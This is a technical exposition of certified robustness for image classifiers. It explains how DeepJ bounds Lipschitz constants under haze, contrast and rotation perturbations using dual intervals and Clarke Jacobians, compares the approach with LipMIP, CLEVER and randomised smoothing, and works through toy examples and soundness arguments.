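RecurJac and LipMIP can handle haze. The haze formula (1 − α)x + α equals x + (1 − x)α. For a fixed image x, this is a layer with a single input α, weights 1 − x and biases x, and it can be placed in front of the network. It is not a problem that only one input varies. The 2022 paper on bound propagation, for example, varies one feature at a time in a network that predicts whether a person has a high income, and proves that the predicted score rises with weekly working hours for 98 of 100 people.

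Contrast needs one more step. With β = 1/(1 − α), the formula before clipping becomes

0.5 + (x − 0.5)β,

which is again a fixed weight times the input plus a constant. ReLUs can do the clipping, since min(1, z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − z) and max(0, z) = ReLU(z). For levels from 0 to a, the new input β ranges from 1 to 1/(1 − a). If L is a Lipschitz bound in β, then L/(1 − a)² is one in α, because β changes with α at the rate 1/(1 − α)². The factor is 1.23 for a = 0.1 and 7.3 for a = 0.63. To certify the class, one can stay with β and avoid the factor.

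LipMIP's result for contrast might no longer be exact. Jordan and Dimakis prove exactness for networks in "general position", which for a network with a single input means that no two ReLUs have their kink at the same input value. Almost all networks meet this condition, but contrast changes can violate it because pixels of the same grey value all reach black or white at the same contrast level. The result would still be a valid upper bound.

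Laurel and colleagues list contrast among the perturbations that earlier tools cannot handle, but this is true only of the formula they use, not the perturbation itself. They compare DeepJ only with a product of separate constants, even for haze. They could have compared it directly with RecurJac, since one of their test networks is a fully connected design from the RecurJac paper.

The same change of parameter doesn't work for rotation. Each source position depends on both cos θ and sin θ, and no single new parameter can turn both into straight-line functions, because the point (cos θ, sin θ) moves along a circle as θ changes. Bilinear interpolation then multiplies the source coordinates together, which adds more nonlinearity. The change of parameter also fails for contrast followed by haze, because the haze level multiplies a pixel value that varies with the contrast level.

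Recent Lipschitz tools have not changed this. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends exact computation from ReLU networks to all continuous piecewise linear functions with finitely many pieces, including max-pooling and sorting activations. Clipped contrast is such a function of β, but rotation is not. The worst-case running time is still exponential, although a run can be stopped at any time and still give valid lower and upper bounds. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* and *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) both define the local constant over a ball around the network's input.

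### Derivatives at single points

Automatic differentiation has none of these restrictions. It can differentiate a network composed with a rotation at almost any angle, but only at one angle at a time. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest slope anywhere in the range, so the largest slope in a sample of angles is only a lower bound on it.

Sampling the slope can greatly underestimate the Lipschitz constant. The pixel in the earlier rotation example has a slope of about −2 per radian up to 5.7 degrees and about −7 just after. On the range from 0 to 5.9 degrees, sampling at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 degrees gives a largest absolute slope of 2, but the true constant is 6.96.

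Comparing outputs at pairs of inputs has the same weakness, since it gives only average slopes. CLEVER, a 2018 method, tries to correct for the missed maximum by fitting an extreme value distribution to the sampled gradients. Jordan and Dimakis compared several methods' estimates with the exact constants from LipMIP. They used small networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7, with ε = 0.1, and others trained on synthetic data. The table gives each method's average error. FastLip is the predecessor of RecurJac.

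| Method | Type of result | Error, digits | Error, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | lower bound | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | estimate | −37% | +28% |
| FastLip | upper bound | +63% | +388% |
| Product of layer norms | upper bound | +213% | +997% |

CLEVER's estimate was too low in one setting and too high in the other, so it is not a bound in either direction. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, because an L that is 42% too small makes the supposedly safe range (the margin divided by 2L) 1.7 times too wide.

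Sampling is still useful for checking other methods. A single angle is much easier to sample densely than 784 pixels, and if the largest sampled slope is close to a certified upper bound, the bound must be tight. Splittgerber similarly uses the Jacobian's norm at a few random points as a lower bound to start the search.

### Randomised smoothing

Fischer and colleagues avoid derivatives by certifying a different classifier. From a network f they build a smoothed classifier g, which rotates the image by many random angles and returns the class that f chooses most often. The angles come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the most frequent class has a probability of at least p_A and every other class at most p_B. If rotations simply added up, g would then give the same answer for every rotation of up to

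(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. With σ = 10 degrees, p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, this gives 5 × (1.645 + 1.645), or about 16 degrees.

This is the usual rule, margin divided by 2L, where each class's score is Φ⁻¹ of its probability and L = 1/σ. The Lipschitz constant depends only on the noise, so f can have any architecture and any number of kinks.

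Since interpolated rotations don't add up exactly, Fischer and colleagues smooth f a second time, with random pixel noise, so that it tolerates differences up to a size E between an image rotated twice and one rotated once by the total angle. They offer three versions:

- BaseSPT ignores the differences, so for rotation its guarantee is only heuristic.
- DistSPT estimates E from training images, and its guarantee holds with a stated probability for a new image from the same source.
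- IndivSPT computes E for the particular image received, by working out which originals could have produced it.

For rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, they report a provable accuracy of 73% on Restricted ImageNet, whose images are much larger than CIFAR10's. This guarantee is distributional. TSS, the other smoothing method, handles rotation with the Lipschitz bound for interpolated pixels described earlier.

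Contrast changes pose a similar problem. Without clipping, applying two contrast changes multiplies their factors 1/(1 − α), so the logarithms of the factors add, as the theorem requires. Clipping breaks this when the random noise lowers the contrast. For example, doubling the contrast turns a pixel of 0.9 white, and halving it afterward gives 0.75 instead of the original 0.9.

The guarantee also implies little about f. Suppose f misclassifies a digit only between 7.0 and 7.1 degrees. With σ = 10 degrees, at most 0.4% of the random angles fall in that interval, so g can still get a certificate for the whole range even though f fails inside it. To benefit from the certificate, one has to replace f with g and run the network many times per image. Since p_A and p_B are estimated from a finite sample, the certificate also has some probability of being wrong.

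### Earlier work on differentiating programs

Programming-language researchers aimed more broadly to differentiate or bound whole programs, including their branches. Laurel and colleagues review this work and explain why none of it gave a usable bound for perturbed images. In 2011, Chaudhuri and co-authors proved Lipschitz properties of programs, but they used the ordinary Jacobian, which doesn't exist at a kink. A follow-up replaced a non-differentiable program with a smooth approximation, but a bound for the approximation may not hold for the original, because smoothing can flatten a short, steep stretch.

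Edalat and co-authors developed a theory of derivatives over whole ranges of inputs. The 2004 version covers functions of one variable on [0, 1]. A score depends only on the angle, whose range can be rescaled to [0, 1], but the program computes the score in steps that combine several quantities, such as the weighted average of four pixels, and each step needs a rule for several variables. Later versions allow several inputs, but only one output and a limited set of operations that excludes division. The limit of one output is minor because each score can be treated separately. A 2013 version requires every Lipschitz constant to be below 1, which rules out the rotation of a digit because the slope of a single pixel can reach 7. Laurel and colleagues add that this line of work had no implementation for Clarke Jacobians over ranges.

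Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) have since closed that gap for networks. In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, they turn Edalat's derivative, which coincides with Clarke's, into a working algorithm. They prove that its bounds are sound and that, for differentiable networks and ReLU networks in general position, the bounds can get as close to the true Lipschitz constant as desired. Their program rounds outwards at every step. LipMIP doesn't, and they demonstrate that this can make its results inaccurate. They describe their method as validated but not scalable, and they consider only changes to the network's input measured in a norm.

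The closest predecessor of DeepJ is λ_S, a programming language that Sherman and co-authors presented in 2021. It defines Clarke Jacobians for a wide class of programs, but mainly at single inputs, with only a partial extension to intervals. DeepJ takes the core of this language, without recursion or unbounded loops, and adds general branches. It also defines every operation on intervals, so one calculation covers all angles between two limits.

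## Computing the bound with dual intervals

DeepJ computes the value and derivative of every intermediate quantity together, over a range of angles or contrast levels. It combines two older techniques, dual numbers and interval arithmetic. Dual numbers carry a derivative alongside a value at a single point, and interval arithmetic extends the calculation to a range.

### Dual numbers

A dual number has the form a + bε, where a and b are real numbers and ε is a nonzero symbol with ε² = 0. In a calculation, a is the value of a quantity and b is its derivative. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) traces dual numbers to Clifford in 1873, and the general method of computing derivatives alongside values to Wengert in 1964.

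The usual rules of algebra, together with ε² = 0, produce the rules of calculus. Addition adds the derivatives:

(a + bε) + (c + dε) = (a + c) + (b + d)ε.

Multiplying out a product gives a term bdε², which is 0, and leaves the product rule:

(a + bε)(c + dε) = ac + (ad + bc)ε.

For a quotient, multiplying top and bottom by c − dε removes ε from the denominator and gives the quotient rule:

(a + bε)/(c + dε) = a/c + ((bc − ad)/c²)ε.

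A smooth function f turns a + bε into f(a) + f′(a)·b·ε. These are the first two terms of its Taylor series, and all later terms vanish because they contain ε², which is zero. Applying g and then f gives f′(g(a))·g′(a)·b as the coefficient of ε, which is the chain rule.

To differentiate with respect to the contrast level α, a program gives α the coefficient 1, since the derivative of α with respect to itself is 1. All constants get the coefficient 0. At α = 0.05, for example, the contrast formula (x − 0.5α)/(1 − α) for a pixel of 0.95 becomes

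(0.925 − 0.5ε)/(0.95 − ε) = 0.974 + 0.499ε.

The pixel has brightened to 0.974 and is brightening at a rate of 0.499. The derivative formula (x − 0.5)/(1 − α)² gives the same rate, 0.45/0.9025, but the program computed it without that formula, using only a rule for each operation.

### Ranges in place of numbers

Laurel and colleagues replace both numbers with ranges. The dual interval [a, b] + [c, d]ε stands for a quantity whose value lies between a and b and whose derivative lies between c and d, for every parameter value in the range under study. Write A and C for two value ranges, and B and D for the matching derivative ranges. The rules then look the same as before, with interval arithmetic doing the calculations:

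- Sum: (A + C) + (B + D)ε.
- Product: AC + (AD + BC)ε.
- Quotient: A/C + ((BC − AD)/C²)ε, provided that C does not contain 0.
- Smooth function f: f(A) + (f′(A)·B)ε, where f(A) and f′(A) are ranges that contain all values of f and f′ on A.

For the earlier function x(x − 1) on [0, 1], the input x is [0, 1] + [1, 1]ε, and x − 1 is [−1, 0] + [1, 1]ε. Multiplying them gives the value range [−1, 0], and the product rule gives the derivative range [0, 1] + [−1, 0] = [−1, 1]. The formula 2x − 1 gave the same derivative range.

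Multiplying two dual intervals takes twelve ordinary multiplications, four for each of the three interval products. If a divisor's range contains 0, the quotient rule cannot give a finite bound, and DeepJ returns the set of all possible values. This happens for contrast if the range of α includes 1.

A dual interval doesn't record which values go with which derivatives. For x² on [0, 1], the value range is [0, 1] and the derivative range is [0, 2]. The pair allows a value of 0 with a derivative of 2, although no x has both. Later operations must account for such impossible combinations, so the ranges tend to widen as the calculation proceeds.

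### Branches

For a branch that uses f₁ if f₀ > c and f₂ otherwise, DeepJ first computes the value range of f₀. It ignores the derivative of f₀, because f₀ only selects a formula. There are three cases:

- If the whole value range lies above c, DeepJ evaluates only f₁.
- If the whole value range lies below c, it evaluates only f₂.
- If the range contains c, it evaluates both and joins the results. The join of two ranges is the smallest range that contains both, and DeepJ joins the value ranges and the derivative ranges separately.

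The join serves the same purpose as the convex hull in the Clarke Jacobian. It contains the slopes on both sides of the kink and all slopes between them. Evaluating both branches can require a lot of computation when branches are nested.

If the condition compares an input variable with a constant, DeepJ also narrows the input for each branch. For example, the absolute value of x is x if x > 0 and −x otherwise. On [−1, 2], DeepJ evaluates x only on [0, 2] and −x only on [−1, 0], which gives [0, 2] + [1, 1]ε and [0, 1] + [−1, −1]ε. The join is [0, 2] + [−1, 1]ε, which is exact. Without the narrowing, the value range would be [−2, 2]. DeepJ does not narrow the input for conditions on computed quantities, because finding the best way to do so is undecidable in general.

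The pixel from the rotation example, with values of 1, 0.8 and 0.1 in successive rows, shows how the branch rule works at a grid line. At angle θ, its source position has moved s = 10 sin θ rows. The pixel's value is 1 − 0.2s up to the first grid line, at s = 1, and 1.5 − 0.7s between that line and the next. Between 5 and 6 degrees, s ranges over [0.87, 1.05] and its derivative is about 9.95 per radian, so whether s exceeds 1 is undecided. The first formula gives a slope of about −1.99 and the second about −6.97. The join of the two slopes is [−6.97, −1.99], which gives a bound of 6.97, barely above the true constant of 6.96.

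The same pixel also shows why Laurel and colleagues wanted general branches for bilinear interpolation. Bilinear interpolation can also be written as a single sum over pixels, each with its own weight, but then the weights contain kinks of their own. Near s = 1, interval arithmetic gives these slopes for the three weights:

| Row | Pixel value | Slope of its weight |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 1 | [−9.96, 0] |
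| s = 1 | 0.8 | [−9.96, 9.96] |
| s = 2 | 0.1 | [0, 9.96] |

Multiplying by the pixel values and adding gives [−17.9, 9.0], a bound of 17.9 for the same function over the same range. The sum treats the weights as if each could independently be on either side of the grid line. Using a separate branch for each cell computes all the weights on the same side, so every slope in the join comes from a single cell's formula.

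Even with the branches, DeepJ computes a value range of [0.77, 0.89], although the pixel never exceeds 0.83 between 5 and 6 degrees. The range is wider than necessary because DeepJ evaluates the second cell's formula over the whole range of positions, including those in the first cell.

### The procedure

DeepJ is a C++ program that redefines the arithmetic operators to work on dual intervals. The code for the perturbation and the network can therefore look like ordinary code. For one image and one parameter, the calculation goes as follows:

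1. Fix the image. Turn each pixel value x into [x, x] + [0, 0]ε, and do the same for the network's weights and all other constants.
2. Give the parameter its range and the derivative [1, 1]. For contrast or haze up to a level a, this is [0, a] + [1, 1]ε. For rotation by up to t radians in either direction, it is [−t, t] + [1, 1]ε.
3. Evaluate the perturbation, which gives one dual interval for each pixel of the altered image.
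4. Apply the normalisation. The subtraction shifts only the value range, while the division rescales both ranges, so for MNIST a derivative range of [0, 0.62] becomes [0, 2.01].
5. Evaluate the network layer by layer. A fully connected or convolutional layer consists of products with constants and sums, and each activation is either a smooth function or a branch.
6. Read off the derivative range of each score. Together they form the interval Clarke Jacobian, a matrix of ranges that contains every Clarke Jacobian on the parameter range.
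7. Take the norm. For each score, find the larger absolute value of the two ends of its derivative range. The largest of these numbers is the Lipschitz bound in the ℓ∞ norm.

With several parameters, the matrix has one column for each, and Laurel and colleagues take the largest row sum of these absolute values. If a score's derivative lies in [−2, 1] for haze and in [−3, 5] for rotation, its row sum is 2 + 5 = 7. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) uses the same last step for networks with differentiable activations. Its algorithm computes a range for each entry of the network's Jacobian over a box of inputs, and the norm of this matrix of ranges is a certified local Lipschitz constant.

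Each parameter needs its own pass, where its derivative is [1, 1] and the others' are [0, 0]. If two parameters had the derivative [1, 1] in the same pass, the result would be the sum of their derivatives, and a slope of 3 for haze would cancel a slope of −3 for rotation. The value ranges are the same in every pass, so a program can compute them once and run the passes in parallel.

This is forward propagation, from the parameter to the scores. Neural network training instead uses reverse propagation, which evaluates the function, stores the intermediate values, and then works backwards from an output to find its derivatives with respect to all inputs at once. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, ordinary derivatives take one pass per input with forward propagation and one per output with reverse propagation. Training has millions of inputs (the weights) and one output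 (the error), so reverse propagation needs far less computation there. For a rotated digit with one angle and ten scores, forward propagation needs one pass and reverse propagation needs ten.

The survey also gives timings for a function from physics with a single output. With 50 input variables, computing all the derivatives in forward mode took 7.7 times as long as evaluating the function, while reverse mode took 2.0 times as long. With one variable, forward mode was slightly faster, taking 1.3 times as long as evaluating the function, compared with 1.5 for reverse mode. Forward mode also doesn't have to store the intermediate values.

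### Two pixels and two layers

The toy network of Laurel and colleagues is small enough to follow by hand. It has a light pixel of 0.95, a dark pixel of 0.2, and contrast levels from 0 to 0.1. There is no normalisation. Write p for the light pixel after the contrast change and q for the dark one. The hidden layer and the two scores are

h₁ = tanh(p + q),  h₂ = tanh(p − q),
s₁ = tanh(h₁ + h₂),  s₂ = tanh(h₁ − h₂),

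where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1 and derivative 1 − tanh².

The input α is [0, 0.1] + [1, 1]ε. For the light pixel, the numerator 0.95 − 0.5α is [0.9, 0.95] + [−0.5, −0.5]ε, and the denominator 1 − α is [0.9, 1] + [−1, −1]ε. The quotient's value lies in [0.9/1, 0.95/0.9] = [0.9, 1.06]. Its derivative range is

(−0.5 · [0.9, 1] + [0.9, 0.95]) / [0.81, 1] = [0.4, 0.5] / [0.81, 1] = [0.4, 0.62].

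The next step is the clip at white, min(1, ·). The range [0.9, 1.06] contains 1, so the pixel may or may not have turned white. A white pixel has a slope of 0, and joining 0 with [0.4, 0.62] gives [0, 0.62]. For the value, Laurel and colleagues take the minimum of the ranges, [0.9, 1], which is narrower than the join of the two branches. The clip at black changes nothing because the value stays above 0. The same calculation for the dark pixel gives [0.15, 0.22] + [−0.43, −0.25]ε, and neither clip affects it.

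In the hidden layer, p + q has the derivative range [0 − 0.43, 0.62 − 0.25] = [−0.43, 0.37]. Its value lies in [1.05, 1.22], where tanh has a slope between 0.29 and 0.39. Multiplying the derivative range by the slope range gives a derivative range of [−0.17, 0.14] for h₁. The remaining steps follow the same pattern. The table lists the ranges that Laurel and colleagues print. Its last column gives the true derivative ranges, calculated by differentiating the formulas, up to the level at which the light pixel turns white.

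| Quantity | Value | Derivative | True derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (light pixel) | [0.9, 1] | [0, 0.62] | [0.45, 0.56] |
| q (dark pixel) | [0.15, 0.22] | [−0.43, −0.25] | [−0.37, −0.30] |
| p + q | [1.05, 1.22] | [−0.43, 0.37] | [0.15, 0.19] |
| p − q | [0.67, 0.85] | [0.25, 1.05] | [0.75, 0.93] |
| h₁ | [0.78, 0.84] | [−0.17, 0.14] | [0.050, 0.060] |
| h₂ | [0.59, 0.69] | [0.13, 0.68] | [0.45, 0.49] |
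| s₁ | [0.88, 0.91] | [−0.01, 0.19] | [0.098, 0.099] |
| s₂ | [0.09, 0.24] | [−0.84, 0.012] | [−0.43, −0.38] |

The interval Clarke Jacobian consists of the ranges [−0.01, 0.19] and [−0.84, 0.012], and its norm is 0.84 when computed from rounded intermediate results. Without the rounding the norm is 0.845, so a certificate with two decimals should state 0.85. The difference hardly matters in a toy example, but a bound is sound only if every rounding goes outwards.

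### The exact constant

For a function this small, ordinary calculus gives the true constant. Let r = 1/(1 − α). Before clipping, the light pixel is 0.5 + 0.45r and the dark one 0.5 − 0.3r, so p + q = 1 + 0.15r and p − q = 0.75r. Since r changes at the rate r², the derivative of s₂ is

r² · (1 − s₂²) · (0.15(1 − h₁²) − 0.75(1 − h₂²)).

At α = 0.1, r² is 1.235, and the derivative of s₂ is 1.235 × 0.980 × (0.048 − 0.401) = −0.427. The derivative is −0.385 at α = 0 and −0.406 at α = 0.05, so s₂ falls fastest at the upper end of the range. The slope of s₁ never exceeds 0.1, so the local Lipschitz constant is 0.427, about half of DeepJ's bound.

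The light pixel turns white at α = 0.1, so the function has a kink there. Just beyond the kink, only the dark pixel changes, and the slope of s₂ is −0.311. The Clarke Jacobian of s₂ at the kink is [−0.427, −0.311], and the constant stays at 0.427.

### Where the bound loses precision

The first loss of precision occurs in the quotient rule. For the light pixel, the numerator is −0.5(1 − α) + 0.95 − 0.5α, which equals exactly 0.45 because α cancels. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of α as independent and gives [0.4, 0.5], where the lower end combines the first term at α = 0 with the second at α = 0.1. This dependency problem again widens the result, from a true slope range of [0.45, 0.56] to [0.4, 0.62].

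The clip also loosens the bound. The light pixel reaches white only at the very end of the range, but the interval quotient extends to 1.06, so DeepJ has to include a slope of 0 for the whole range. The bound loosens further because the network uses p twice. The lower end of the range for h₁, −0.17, occurs if the light pixel has a slope of 0 (already white), and the upper end for h₂, 0.68, occurs if it has a slope of 0.62 (still brightening). Subtracting h₂ from h₁ combines these two ends, so the bound of 0.84 assumes that the pixel has both slopes at once, which is impossible.

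One can measure each loss by removing it and recalculating the bound. With exact ranges for the two quotients, the bound falls from 0.845 to 0.67. With the slope of 0 also removed, it falls to 0.52. The remaining gap, between 0.52 and 0.43, comes from the two network layers. The quotient rule and the clip therefore cause over three quarters of the excess in this example, although a network with many layers could lose precision in many more places.

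The loss in the quotient rule is avoidable without any change to DeepJ. Writing the contrast formula as

0.5 + (x − 0.5)/(1 − α)

leaves only one occurrence of α, and the dual-interval rules then give the exact value and derivative ranges for both pixels. The bound of 0.67 is thus available from a single pass. For the toy network, rewriting the perturbation helps more than splitting the original range into two. Laurel, Qian and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation*, take a more general approach, in which the tool bounds all the nonlinear operations of the quotient rule together instead of one at a time.

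### Splitting the range

Interval arithmetic loses less precision on a narrow parameter range, because the values it uses for two occurrences of α cannot differ as much. DeepJ therefore splits the range into equal pieces, runs the whole procedure on each, and takes the largest resulting bound.

For the toy network, the pieces are [0, 0.05] and [0.05, 0.1]:

| | α in [0, 0.05] | α in [0.05, 0.1] |
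|---|---|---|
| Light pixel, derivative before clipping | [0.43, 0.53] | [0.47, 0.59] |
| Light pixel, derivative after clipping | [0, 0.53] | [0, 0.59] |
| Dark pixel, derivative | [−0.36, −0.28] | [−0.40, −0.30] |
| s₁, derivative | [0.003, 0.14] | [0.003, 0.14] |
| s₂, derivative | [−0.67, −0.06] | [−0.72, −0.06] |

The bound for the whole range is the larger of 0.67 and 0.72. One cut has lowered it from 0.845 to 0.72 and removed about 30% of the excess over the true constant.

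In the lower half, the light pixel never gets brighter than 0.974, so it is never clipped. But its interval quotient is [0.925, 1], which reaches 1. DeepJ skips a branch only if a strict inequality rules it out, so it still includes the slope of 0. If the quotient's upper end were slightly below 1, the bound for this half would have been 0.53.

Splitting also shows whether each score rises or falls. Without it, both derivative ranges contain 0, so they don't determine the direction of either score. With two pieces, the derivative of s₁ is always positive and that of s₂ is always negative. The first class starts with the higher score, so its lead grows as the contrast increases. This certifies the prediction for all levels up to 0.1 without the Lipschitz bound.

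More pieces give diminishing returns here. The next table shows the same calculation for the published contrast formula and the rewritten one, rounded to the nearest hundredth.

| Number of pieces | Bound, published formula | Bound, rewritten formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 25 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Both columns approach 0.60 rather than the true 0.43. However narrow the last piece is, it contains α = 0.1, where the light pixel turns white. DeepJ therefore always bounds this pixel's slope there by the range from 0 to 0.56, and the calculation can still take one end of that range for h₁ and the other for h₂. Splitting removes the excess wherever the function is smooth, but not at a kink whose slopes affect a score along several paths. Cutting exactly at the kink would help only if DeepJ then used just the formula that applies inside each piece.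 This would be valid because the slope at a single endpoint doesn't affect how much a continuous function can change over the piece.

### Why the largest bound covers the whole range

The bound for each piece compares only parameter values within that piece, but the final bound must also hold for values in different pieces. Suppose s lies in the lower piece, t in the upper one, and m is the point where they meet. If L₁ and L₂ are the bounds for the pieces and L is the larger of them, then

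‖g(s) − g(t)‖ ≤ ‖g(s) − g(m)‖ + ‖g(m) − g(t)‖ ≤ L₁(m − s) + L₂(t − m) ≤ L(t − s).

The first step is the triangle inequality applied to g(s), g(m) and g(t). The last step holds because m − s and t − m add up to t − s. With more pieces, the same argument applies at every cut between s and t.

The pieces must therefore cover the range without gaps. If the procedure ran only on [0, 0.04] and [0.06, 0.1], the scores could change by any amount as α goes from 0.04 to 0.06, and neither bound would reflect it. Averaging the bounds isn't valid either, because the bound for two values of α in the upper half may have to be the full 0.72.

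For a given pair of parameter values, the middle expression in the inequality gives a tighter guarantee than L. Between α = 0 and α = 0.1, the toy network's scores can change by at most 0.672 × 0.05 + 0.720 × 0.05 = 0.070, compared with 0.072 from the largest bound alone. The gain is larger when one short piece has a much larger bound than the rest.

With two parameters, the range is a rectangle and the pieces are smaller rectangles. The smaller rectangles split the straight line between any two points into sections whose lengths add up to the whole distance, so the same argument applies. But the number of pieces grows faster. Cutting each parameter's range into nine gives 81 rectangles, and each needs one pass per parameter, for a total of 162. The passes for different rectangles are independent, so DeepJ runs them in parallel.

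## What makes the bound sound

The number that DeepJ returns is a valid Lipschitz bound if four mathematical statements hold:

1. The local Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm of any matrix in the Clarke Jacobians over the region.
2. Simple rules for sums, products and other operations give sets that contain the Clarke Jacobian.
3. Applied to ranges, these rules give a matrix of ranges that contains the Clarke Jacobian at every point of the region.
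4. The dual-interval calculation produces this matrix, and the norm of the matrix is at least the Lipschitz constant.

Laurel and colleagues take the first statement from Jordan and Dimakis and most of the second from Clarke, and prove the rest. All four statements apply to exact real arithmetic and the formula as written. A certificate for a deployed classifier also depends on how the computer rounds and which perturbation the program computes.

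### From slopes to the Lipschitz constant

With one parameter, the proof of the first statement is short. A Lipschitz function g has a derivative at almost every angle, and its change between two angles s < t is the integral

g(t) − g(s) = ∫ₛᵗ g′(θ) dθ.

The angles where g has no derivative have total length zero, so they don't affect the integral. If the norm of g′ never exceeds M, the norm of the integral is at most M(t − s), so M is a Lipschitz constant. If M is the smallest such bound, no smaller constant works, because near an angle where the norm of g′ is almost M, a small change in angle changes g by almost M times as much.

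*LipBaB* (2021), an exact method for ReLU networks, concludes that one can compute the Lipschitz constant without considering the points where the network is not differentiable. Clarke Jacobians are still useful because they provide a rule at every angle, so a proof can follow the program operation by operation without tracking exceptions.

The argument applies only to functions that have a Lipschitz constant. The Cantor function does not have one. It climbs continuously from 0 to 1 although its derivative is 0 almost everywhere, so a constant computed from those derivative values would wrongly be 0.

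With two parameters, the straight line between two points can run along kinks for its whole length. For example, the function max(x, y) has no derivative anywhere on the diagonal x = y. Jordan and Dimakis handle this case by proving that the slope along such a line never exceeds the largest slope at nearby points where the derivative exists.

Their theorem allows the region to be any open set, but the proof integrates along the line segment between two points, so the region must also contain that segment. Without this condition, the theorem can fail. Suppose the region consists of the open intervals (0, 1) and (2, 3), and a function is 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Its derivative is 0 throughout the region, but its Lipschitz constant is 1, because the function changes by 1 between points just below 1 and just above 2. The mistake doesn't affect DeepJ, because a range of angles or a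 rectangle of two parameters always contains the segment between any two of its points. DeepJ's ranges also include their endpoints, unlike open sets, but if the function is continuous, a bound that holds arbitrarily close to an endpoint also holds at the endpoint.

### Rules that give too large a set

Adding the Clarke Jacobians of two functions can give a larger set than the Clarke Jacobian of their sum, whereas ordinary derivatives add exactly. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its derivative at 0 is 1. Each of the two terms has the Clarke set [0, 1] at 0, and adding the sets gives [0, 2]. This contains the true derivative, so a bound of 2 is valid, though twice as large as necessary. Software that sets the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0 returns a derivative of 0 for the same function, which would be false as a Lipschitz bound.

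The product and quotient rules also give sets that contain the Clarke Jacobian but can be larger than it. A chain rule holds only in some cases, such as when the outer function is smooth. Laurel and colleagues therefore build their language only from operations that have a rule.

Jordan and Dimakis prove that, for ReLU networks in general position, the chain rule gives exactly the Clarke Jacobian if it is applied with every slope between 0 and 1 for each ReLU at its kink. The example isn't in general position because both ReLUs have their kink at 0. Rotation also brings many kinks together, since most pixels near an edge have one at θ = 0. The rules are therefore likely to lose precision at the unrotated image.

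Computing a Clarke Jacobian one parameter at a time can make the bound unsound. This method differentiates with respect to each parameter while holding the others fixed, then puts the results side by side in a matrix. It works for ordinary derivatives, but it can miss elements of the Clarke Jacobian. For example, the function min(|x|, |y|) is 0 along both axes, so each partial derivative at the origin is 0 and the method gives the matrix (0, 0). But just off the axes the function has a slope of 1 or −1 in one of the two directions, and its Clarke Jacobian at the origin contains (1, 0) and (0, 1).

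A program would make this mistake if it bounded the effect of haze on an unrotated image and the effect of rotation on an image without haze, then combined the two bounds. DeepJ also makes one pass per parameter, but every pass uses the full ranges of both parameters. For min(|x|, |y|) around the origin, each pass gives the slope range [−1, 1].

The rules also assume that the smooth operations have continuous derivatives. Consider x² sin(1/x), with the value 0 at x = 0. Its derivative at 0 is 0, because the function never exceeds x² in size. Everywhere else the derivative is

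2x sin(1/x) − cos(1/x).

As x approaches 0, the first term goes to 0 while the second keeps oscillating between −1 and 1. The Clarke set at 0 is therefore [−1, 1], even though the ordinary derivative exists there.

Laurel and colleagues write that the Clarke Jacobian reduces to the ordinary one wherever the latter exists, but this can fail where the derivative isn't continuous. Their definition of a piecewise differentiable function has the same weakness, since it requires only that the pieces be differentiable. DeepJ's results are unaffected because its built-in functions, such as sine, exponential and tanh, all have continuous derivatives on the inputs it accepts. For the division 1/x, DeepJ returns the set of all possible values if the range of x contains 0. But anyone who adds an operation to the tool has to check that the operation's derivative is continuous.

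### Containment over the whole range

The central soundness theorem is that DeepJ's matrix of ranges contains the Clarke Jacobian at every point in the region. Laurel and colleagues prove it by induction on the structure of the program, first checking constants and input variables and then showing that each operation preserves the property.

For a constant, both the Clarke Jacobian and the range are 0, and for the parameter itself both are 1. For a product f₁f₂, suppose the ranges contain the values and derivatives of f₁ and f₂ at a given angle. The product rule at that angle multiplies and adds numbers from these ranges, so the interval version of the rule produces a range that contains the result. Sums, quotients and smooth functions work the same way.

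Branches need more care. Suppose that a program uses f₁ if f₀ > c and f₂ otherwise, and that f₁ and f₂ are equal on the boundary between the two cases. Let θ be any angle in the range.

- **f₀(θ) is above c.** Only f₁ matters near θ, so the Clarke Jacobian is that of f₁. The computed range of f₀ contains f₀(θ), so it can't lie entirely below c, and DeepJ evaluates f₁, either alone or together with f₂. If it narrows the input to the part where f₀ ≥ c, θ remains inside. By the induction hypothesis, the result for f₁ contains the Clarke Jacobian, and joining it with the result for f₂ only makes it larger.
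- **f₀(θ) is below c.** The same argument applies with f₁ and f₂ exchanged.
- **f₀(θ) equals c.** The Clarke Jacobian lies in the convex hull of those of f₁ and f₂. The range of f₀ contains c, so DeepJ evaluates both formulas. Narrowing keeps θ in both inputs because each includes the boundary. The join contains both results and, being a range, every weighted average of them.

However, the published conditions for branches are incomplete because they don't require f₀ to be continuous. Let h be 1 for x > 0 and −1 otherwise, and let a second branch, with f₀ = h, return 1 if h > 0 and 0 otherwise. Since h never equals 0, the two formulas never have to agree. The second function therefore meets all the stated conditions, although it jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. DeepJ's rules would join two slopes of 0 and give a bound of 0. A program that finds the interpolation cell by rounding the source position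 down to a whole number can contain a discontinuous condition like this. One should therefore compare the formulas at the positions where the program switches between them.

### From ranges to one number

The soundness theorem applies to a matrix that the rules define recursively, while DeepJ computes dual intervals, working forward from the parameter. Laurel and colleagues prove by a second induction that the two give the same result, because each dual-interval operation performs the same interval calculation as the matching rule.

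This equality depends on using the same operations. The formal language has no division, only the reciprocal 1/f, so a quotient must be written as a product with a reciprocal. For the light pixel in the toy network, this gives a slope range of [0.34, 0.67] before clipping. In the worked example, applying the quotient rule directly gives the narrower range [0.4, 0.62]. Both ranges are sound, but the narrower one relies on applying interval arithmetic separately to the quotient rule.

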